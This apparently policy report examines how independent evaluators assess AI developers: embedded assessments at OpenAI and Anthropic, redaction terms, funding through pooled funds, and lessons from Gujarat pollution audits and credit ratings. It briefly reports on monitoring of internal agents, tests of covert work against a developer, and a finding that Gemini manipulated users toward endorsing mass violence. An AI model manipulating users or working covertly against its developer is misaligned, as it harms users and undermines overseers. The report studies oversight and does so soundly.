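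Charnock and colleagues explain in their paper on embedded assessments why documents, interviews and tests work better together. For example, a monitor may cover all agents according to a document, but an engineer may mention in an interview that one team's agents run on a different system. A test can then show whether the monitor covers those agents too. An evaluator with only the document would have no reason to ask about them.

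Working on site can also make a company more willing to give evaluators access. Evaluators can use the company's own laptops in a locked room, so no credentials are sent over the internet and no files leave the building. The researchers argue that embedded evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than employees do if their contracts temporarily bar them from joining a competitor, since employees may be free to join one immediately.

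METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in three such exercises in 2026. In two of them it worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI: monitoring | METR and Redwood at OpenAI: Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | July and August 2026 |
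| People and time | One person for three weeks | One person from each organisation | Three people for six days |
| What they examined | Part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents | OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents | How the agents behaved during the incident |
| Access | The systems under test | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Transcripts and other data from OpenAI |
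| Main limits | One person, a narrow subject and no firm plan to return | Escorts on site; they did not verify OpenAI's fixes | They could not query the main model or directly access relevant infrastructure data |

The exercise at Anthropic found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones, but METR's report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if the company had refused to act.

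*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, an October Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the monitoring exercise at OpenAI also found new vulnerabilities. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings were partly out of date by the time they left.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much a few extra days of access can matter. OpenAI initially gave the researchers two days on site, then agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. The researchers asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading and requested a more complete set of transcripts. An outsider who had received a single batch of files by email might never have learned that anything was missing.

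Six days were still far too few to read everything, so the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which could bias its other criticisms, but this one comes from the researchers themselves.

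### Does working inside make an evaluator less separate?

An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices will get to know the staff and may come to share their view of which problems are minor. Kalkar and colleagues go further and argue that embedded assessment on a developer's terms risks limiting independent evaluation to the questions developers want answered. Such an assessment would do little for the delivery company, which needs to know how a hiring tool treats the company's applicants, not how well an AI lab supervises its agents.

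Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter, because developers change their systems so often that findings may be wrong within months. As precedents, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the US banking regulator, which keeps examiners on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. They suggest rotating evaluators, or having off-site colleagues review their findings, to reduce the risk that evaluators grow too close to the company.

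The operator of a nuclear plant cannot send its inspectors away, but each of the 2026 AI pilots took place because the developer agreed to it. A developer that chooses when to invite an evaluator may wait until it expects good results. The researchers recognise this problem with one-off reviews and point to unannounced inspections of food and drug factories as one remedy. An AI developer would find surprise visits harder to accommodate, since it may need time to vet visitors and set up their access.

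Embedded evaluators can also keep less of the record, even when they see more of it. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, they worked on devices that "never left the premises". This protects the company's secrets, but it could leave the evaluators without the underlying evidence if someone later disputed their findings. Their agreement with the company should at least require it to preserve everything they relied on, so that another evaluator, a regulator or a court can check it.

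Companies have a legal reason to resist this. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. OpenAI already faces this risk because California has sued it over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about any such demand where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This would protect trade secrets while still letting claimants seek the evidence.

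### What the developer can fairly ask for

Evaluators make mistakes, and a false accusation can seriously harm a company. The developer should therefore receive the full report before publication, have a fixed period to correct factual errors, and be able to publish a reply. It should also be able to redact sensitive passages.

In the hiring example, suppose an evaluator's draft report gives the tool's error rates for applicants with domestic and foreign degrees. If the vendor shows that the evaluator put 15 Canadian degrees in the wrong group, the evaluator should recalculate the rates. The vendor might also ask the evaluator to remove a passage that quotes the vendor's instructions to the model, and it could reply that it has since changed those instructions, but it should not be able to have the two error rates removed.

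Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules along these lines in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues say the rules would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive too. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as one of its reasons for redacting METR's November report.

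The evaluator should therefore be able to tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The 2026 exercises did not all allow this:

- In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. The published report did discuss the significance of the redactions.
- In the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though The Straits Times reports that they expected more transparency in future.
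- METR's wider report on risks at four developers, which included findings from the Anthropic exercise, states that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

A reader of the second report could not tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one. This is worse than blacking out text, which at least shows that something is missing.

Some agreements could go further and include an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether. The public would learn only that an evaluation had taken place, who took part and when. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they recommend that developers be unable to block findings. They are right, because a company could otherwise host several evaluations and publish only the most favorable one. If a company insists on an exit clause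 and uses it, this should be disclosed in the public notice.

A finding can also lead to action without being published. The researchers want each developer to name a senior employee who must respond to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nobody acts. A government body could receive a largely unredacted report even if the public could not.

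### From the September promises to the November terms

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks in the company's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment.

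OpenAI also joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it says it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". That is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by letting an outsider test its controls from a distance for a week.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company.

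| Organisation | What it will examine | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
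| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI owns none of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair given its main audience. The work may well make models safer, but an outside party should not count it as an independent check.

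OpenAI chose all four organisations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Such approval has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where countries must consent to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would become a problem if OpenAI used the screening to reject critics, so Transluce would do well to publish how many people OpenAI turned down and the reasons it gave.

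Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. For six weeks starting in early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. If they disagree, they can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including those Transluce cannot publish.

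Of these terms, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models harms the public most. Those models have no outside users who might notice a fault, so outside evaluation matters most for them.

METR has more control over its scope. It can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

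The rule about staff conversations is more awkward because it lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish evidence against the company that comes only from its employees. If an engineer told Apollo that her team routinely ignored one kind of alarm, and no log confirmed it, Apollo could not publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn that the alarm was being ignored. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and an employee who feared being identified might also prefer it.

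### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Several critics think that these terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

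OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was "deep" and covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because access can be much deeper than evaluators had before and still be far from an employee's. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and it has little reason to understate what it negotiated itself. On the present terms, then, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, at least for Transluce. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole, though he welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord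 and did not mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker commitment.

OpenAI could still prove him wrong. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not agreed on the details. Transluce will also publish which access requests it made, which ones OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

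## What separate evaluation costs and who pays

Transluce charges OpenAI nothing for its assessment, so it has to pay its staff from other sources. Any separate evaluation needs computing power, expert staff and a secure way to examine the system. The developer also spends staff time on it and may have to postpone a release. Afterwards, someone has to handle requests for the record.

### What the money pays for

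Running existing tests can be cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Long tasks and repeated attempts raise the cost. One non-profit that tracks AI progress received $600,000 for computing alone in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page.

Evaluators' accounts understate this cost because developers often provide computing for free. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models). OpenAI will also supply the computing Apollo Research needs for its four months inside the company, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

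Pay accounted for about half of METR's $8.2 million in expenses in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces data from METR's tax return. The highest salary METR itself paid to anyone listed there was $243,560. At that rate, one person testing a company's monitoring system for three weeks would cost about $14,000, and Apollo's six people working for four months would cost about $490,000. Both figures are rough because they leave out preparation, management and the developer's staff time, and Apollo's salaries may differ.

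Someone also has to pay to develop new tests. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations to charities, describes a $500,000 grant to the non-profit FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject at Apart Research. An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points.

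Secure access takes engineering work on both sides. Google and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, have piloted a system in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to a post by Google staff quoted in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer that builds such a system can reuse it for later evaluations. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

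For a leading developer, delay could easily cost more than the evaluation. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 million a week and an evaluation delays its release by three weeks (both figures are invented). The company receives $15 million later than planned, and loses some of it for good if customers choose a rival in the meantime. It can avoid much of the delay by letting evaluators start while the model is still in training.

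The University of California's health systems expected AB 1018, an audit bill, to cost them an initial $42 million. Official estimates like this one are a poor guide to the price of an audit because they often cover other duties too.

### How much money evaluators have

| Organisation | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions in 2024 |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments over six months, announced in August 2026 |
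| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | One donor's general support, October 2026 |
| Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests | $40 million | Investment announced in August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Annual government funding |

Donors promised METR more than five times as much in half a year as it received in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay what they promised over several years. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, $71 million would last almost five years, but METR now plans more ambitious projects, including investigations of AI incidents.

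Worried donors can apparently provide such sums quickly, but they can also stop giving. METR got 99.7% of its 2024 revenue from contributions. Donations are also spread unevenly across subjects, since donors who support an evaluator that studies the loss of control over advanced AI may have no interest in software used for hiring.

### One evaluation for fifty employers

Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring tool, and a separate evaluation of it costs $200,000 (both figures are invented). If each employer commissions its own, they spend $10 million in total.

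Alternatively, they could share one $200,000 evaluation. Handling each employer's request for the record would cost $2,000, and each employer would spend $20,000 testing its own use, such as by running the tool on its past applicants. The total would be $200,000 + 50 × $22,000, or $1.3 million, a saving of 87%.

More generally, if $N$ employers share an evaluation that costs $E$, and each causes $r$ in request costs and spends $t$ on its own tests, the proportion saved is

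$$1 - \frac{1}{N} - \frac{r+t}{E}$$

With ten employers instead of 50, the saving is still 79%. With only one, sharing costs $22,000 more than a separate evaluation, because there is no other employer to share with. Beyond a few dozen employers, adding more makes little difference, and the saving depends mostly on how much testing each employer still has to do.

| Situation | Separate evaluations | Shared evaluation | Saving |
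|---|---|---|---|
| Similar uses, one version of the tool | $10 million | $1.3 million | 87% |
| Ten kinds of job, each needing its own shared evaluation | $10 million | $3.1 million | 69% |
| Unusual uses, each needing $100,000 of extra tests instead of $20,000 | $10 million | $5.3 million | 47% |
| Six versions a year, with all shared and individual tests repeated, compared with one separate evaluation per employer | $10 million | $7.8 million | 22% |

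The last row depends on how often employers would otherwise test the tool. If every employer commissioned a new evaluation for each of the six versions, separate evaluations would cost $60 million and sharing would still save 87%. But few employers would pay $1.2 million a year to keep testing one tool. Most would test it once and rely on results that were soon out of date. Compared with testing once, the shared arrangement saves only 22%, but its results stay current.

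The evaluator need not repeat the full evaluation after every update. Suppose it does one full evaluation and then, after each of the five updates, spends $40,000 rechecking whatever might have changed. If each employer spends $5,000 per update on the new record and a short test of its own, the total cost for the year is $2.75 million. This works only if the vendor tells the evaluator what it changed, and if the model's developer tells the vendor.

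Sharing also depends on a right to the full report, because an employer that gets only a summary may have to pay for the same tests again.

Even with that right, the employers may struggle to organise the shared evaluation. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $4,000 on top of the $22,000. An employer could save the $4,000 by waiting for the others to commission the evaluation, but if enough of them wait, nobody will. The vendor can solve this by paying for the evaluation and adding the cost to its price, but the vendor would then normally choose the evaluator.

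In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to test models on the institute's behalf. Developers could test a model once and share the result with safety institutes around the world, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. They could also keep results private, including bad ones.

### Five ways to pay

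| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Quick, and the company that profits pays | The evaluator depends on its client |
| Deployer | Deployer | Tests can match the actual use | Little access to the developer's systems, and repeated work |
| Philanthropists | Donors and evaluators | No fee from the company | Unpredictable, and shaped by donors' interests |
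| Government | Public authority | Legal powers and access to classified information | Cost to taxpayers and competition for scarce staff |
| Companies, through a compulsory pooled fund | Fund administrator | Companies pay but do not choose | Needs legislation and new institutions |

Developers already pay some evaluators directly. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It is encouraging that Anthropic does not defend the arrangement as permanent.

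An employer that pays for an evaluation has a better reason to want the truth, at least before it buys the tool. Once it has trained its recruiters to use the tool and signed a three-year contract, it may prefer not to hear about problems. Small employers also cannot afford much. The delivery company might be able to pay $20,000 for a test on its own applicants, but probably not $200,000 for a full evaluation.

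Insurers could also fund evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they would want accurate results because they pay for the losses. This makes sense for ordinary claims covered by the policy, such as compensation for unlawful discrimination. It makes less sense for very large disasters, which an insurer may exclude or be unable to pay for. The paper finds little empirical evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company and does not yet recommend any.

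Governments can fund outside evaluators or employ their own. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a public institute suits tests that need classified information or a high degree of independence. For other tests, contracts and grants can bring in specialists and encourage new evaluators, though governments find it harder to check the quality of work they don't supervise. The paper is about who should develop tests, and other organizations can run them. A government could, for example, pay once for a good set of tests for AI hiring tools, and vendors could then pay any of many evaluators to run them.

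### The compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without controlling them. Their proposal works like this:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees into a fund in advance. A public body approves the fund's budget and fees.
2. An administrator runs the fund. It sits within the body that designates evaluators but has its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part.
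3. When a system needs an evaluation, designated evaluators bid by submitting a plan. The administrator rules out those without the necessary expertise, staff or security, and compares prices only among the rest.
4. If several evaluators qualify, the administrator rotates the work or holds a competition. The company can object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
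5. The fund pays the evaluator as it reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection and submitting the report. The evaluator gets no more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for particular conclusions. It would use the designating body's quality reviews to judge evaluators' past work.

Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from it. If applicants with foreign degrees ranked lower after an update, the reserve could pay for a new test without the vendor's agreement. Other parts of the money would pay for shared methods, new evaluators, public reports and administration.

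### What audit oversight and drug review show

One model for the fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. US law requires those companies and securities dealers to pay for the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. The other main model is drug review. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's examination of their trial results.

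These examples show that a law can make an industry fund its own oversight for decades. But neither includes assigning evaluators, the most novel part of the proposal. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the board's fee pays only for supervising them. Drug companies run or commission their own trials, and the agency's staff review the results.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority offers a closer precedent for separating who pays for a review from who chooses the reviewer. It can order an outside expert's review of a financial firm, appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar power for extra assessments. A legislature reluctant to create a fund could start with this power, because a regulator needs it only when it has a specific concern.

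Companies could also set up a fund voluntarily. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what the largest American listed companies pay for financial audits. Even the lowest contribution would have covered METR's entire spending in 2024.

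An independent non-profit would run the proposed fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. But a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, and one that never joined would avoid the fund's evaluations. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee, because a developer that rents its computing power may spend little on capital. A levy that also counted rented computing would be fairer.

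### Fees that burden small firms

A flat fee of $200,000 would be 10% of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $2 million and 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups that can't undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products.

One solution is to exempt smaller companies. Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as MINT notes. A $2 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. This threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks if only large companies can build the most dangerous models, but it would be a poor rule for hiring tools, because a vendor with ten employees can rank a million applicants.

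For these tools, reducing the fee is better than skipping the evaluation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 vendors have a combined revenue of $2 billion and that evaluating all of them costs $5 million, including administration. A fee of 0.25% of revenue would cover this. The vendor with $2 million in revenue would pay $5,000, and the one with $1 billion would pay $2.5 million.

The large vendor could fairly complain that it was paying for its competitors' evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also consider how much work each company's systems require, which would bring the large vendor's fee closer to the cost of its own evaluation. The American precedents also adjust fees for company size. The accounting board bases its fee on a company's market value and exempts the smallest companies. The drug agency can waive the application fee for a small company's first product.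 That fee is now more than $4 million for a drug with clinical data.

### Slow assignment

If a fund spends three weeks collecting bids, two choosing an evaluator and two arranging access, seven weeks pass before testing starts. These figures are invented but not unreasonably high for a public procurement. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so the company might well have replaced the model by the time the evaluator finished.

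The fund should therefore assign an evaluator to a company for a year or two rather than for each release. The evaluator would arrange access once, learn how the company's systems work, and recheck them after important changes. Rotating evaluators after a fixed term, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would limit how close an evaluator and a company became. For urgent cases, the fund could keep a list of evaluators who already have security clearance and pay them from the reserve.

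A queue for evaluations would still hurt a small vendor whose product has not yet had one. If the fund missed a deadline, the law could let the vendor sell the product provisionally, unless a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm.

### Too few evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialist organisations testing advanced AI for safety employ only a few hundred full-time staff in total. It puts METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. However, a new evaluator can raise money much faster than it can train people.

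A right to the record would save scarce expert time as well as money, because employers could share evaluations. If the $200,000 evaluation in the example takes one person six months, 50 employers evaluating separately would need 25 person-years. If they shared one evaluation and each ran its own tests in a tenth of the time, they would need three person-years in total.

The shortage is also probably less severe for hiring tools than for the most advanced models. Someone who tests whether a model could secretly sabotage its developer's work needs rare skills and deep access. Testing a hiring tool for discrimination takes statistics, some programming and knowledge of recruitment, which many more people have. Kalkar and colleagues want designations to cover specific kinds of work, so an evaluator would not have to master both kinds of testing.

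For the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers and letting specialists team up with larger firms. It says this could achieve broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, but not immediate coverage at the highest. Legal risk could still keep good evaluators away from the most dangerous systems, because one lawsuit might cost them far more than they earned in fees. The paper supports limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as injured people can still hold either the developer or the evaluator responsible.

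Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody yet has the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. If a law required thousands of evaluations next year, companies would probably get many quick, superficial ones from inexperienced firms. Legislators should start with the uses where harm is most serious and the tests already work reasonably well, and use the fund to train evaluators for the rest.

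## Whether separate evaluators produce more reliable records

Independence does not guarantee a reliable record, because a fully independent firm can still do a superficial evaluation. Reliability depends on whether someone else can reproduce the result, whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether the report includes everything that bears on the conclusion.

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor reports that the tool makes the right choice for 94% of CVs. Another team runs the same CVs through the same version and also gets 94%, so the result is reproducible. But the vendor counted a choice as right if it matched recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters undervalued foreign degrees, the tool could score well by copying their mistake. And if the vendor also ran a test on foreign degrees but left it out, the report is incomplete even if the 94% is accurate.

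The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes checks that catch different problems. Rerunning a test can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on small changes in wording. Reviewing the method can show that a test meant to measure bioweapons ability only measures general knowledge of microbiology, but it would miss a coding error. In a broader review, reviewers check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its results and whether it relied on favourable results while dismissing others.

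Evaluations can rarely be reproduced exactly, because a model's answers vary by chance. Exact reproduction also requires the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep access to a version after the developer has replaced it.

The argument for separate evaluators is that whoever chooses and pays an evaluator influences its findings, that separation removes this influence, and that a separate evaluator still sees enough to judge the system. Good evidence supports the first claim, but the other two are only partly true.

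### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that payment changes evaluators' findings comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with that regulator to test a different arrangement.

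The existing system had sensible formal rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors. The average reported price was about 24,000 rupees (under $500), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

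The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
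4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others got 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also remeasured emissions at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke) as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it.

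| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

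The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the researchers introduced all three together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The researchers also expect the parts to depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors who were not randomly assigned would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

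### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

The closest AI equivalent is probably a bias audit of a hiring tool, where the vendor can choose and pay the cheapest of several firms. The result applies less directly to a non-profit such as METR, which takes no fee from developers and would lose much of its credibility if it published made-up results. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of how often AI evaluators report falsely.

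Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second team could likewise run the same CVs through a hiring tool and compare the error rates. It would be much harder to back-check a judgement that a model could not secretly sabotage its developer's work, because nobody has a way to measure the correct answer.

Proposals for a compulsory pooled fund would copy the central payment and take the choice of evaluator away from the company. Gujarat is good evidence for these changes only if they are combined with regular checks on the evaluators' work. If a second team rechecked a random 20% of results, an evaluator that falsified ten of them would have an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second team would need the raw record and access to the version the evaluator had tested.

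### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between the two dates to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

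Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's when only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. S&P's ratings rose only where it had the most reason to please the issuer, on bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was modest, about a fifth of a rating category.

A higher rating can also be better informed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after rating agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. The suggested reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract with. This complicates the case for complete separation, because the relationship that gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient may also give it better evidence.

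Ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of home loans, were much less accurate. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) that over 90% of the AAA ratings given to these securities in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk status. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, studied a wider group of securities that included other pooled debt. They found that Moody's downgraded 36,346 separately rated slices of these securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

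The rating agencies earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a more complex product. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found internal emails showing that staff knew the ratings would not hold and delayed stricter criteria to protect market share.

Payment is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. Issuers had paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds for over 30 years without a collapse on this scale. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded that banks and rating agencies had both let mathematical models replace judgement too often. If a model underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices, an agency with no financial interest in the result would have made the same mistake by using it. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the commission's majority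 called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", and four members dissented.

The ratings evidence supports the same concern about AI evaluators as the Gujarat trial, but bias in AI evaluations is harder to detect. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted, so researchers can check the agencies' predictions, but an employer rarely learns whether an applicant it rejected would have done the job well.

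### What influence remains after separation

Changing who pays the evaluator can replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters favour their clients' positions when investors pay. An employer that has already committed to a hiring tool could create the same problem by paying for the tool's evaluation.

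In the same research, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. Giving full reports to unions, researchers and competing evaluators might similarly reduce bias among AI evaluators, who would have more reason to be careful if someone capable might check their work.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer's goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it needs non-public models and free computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

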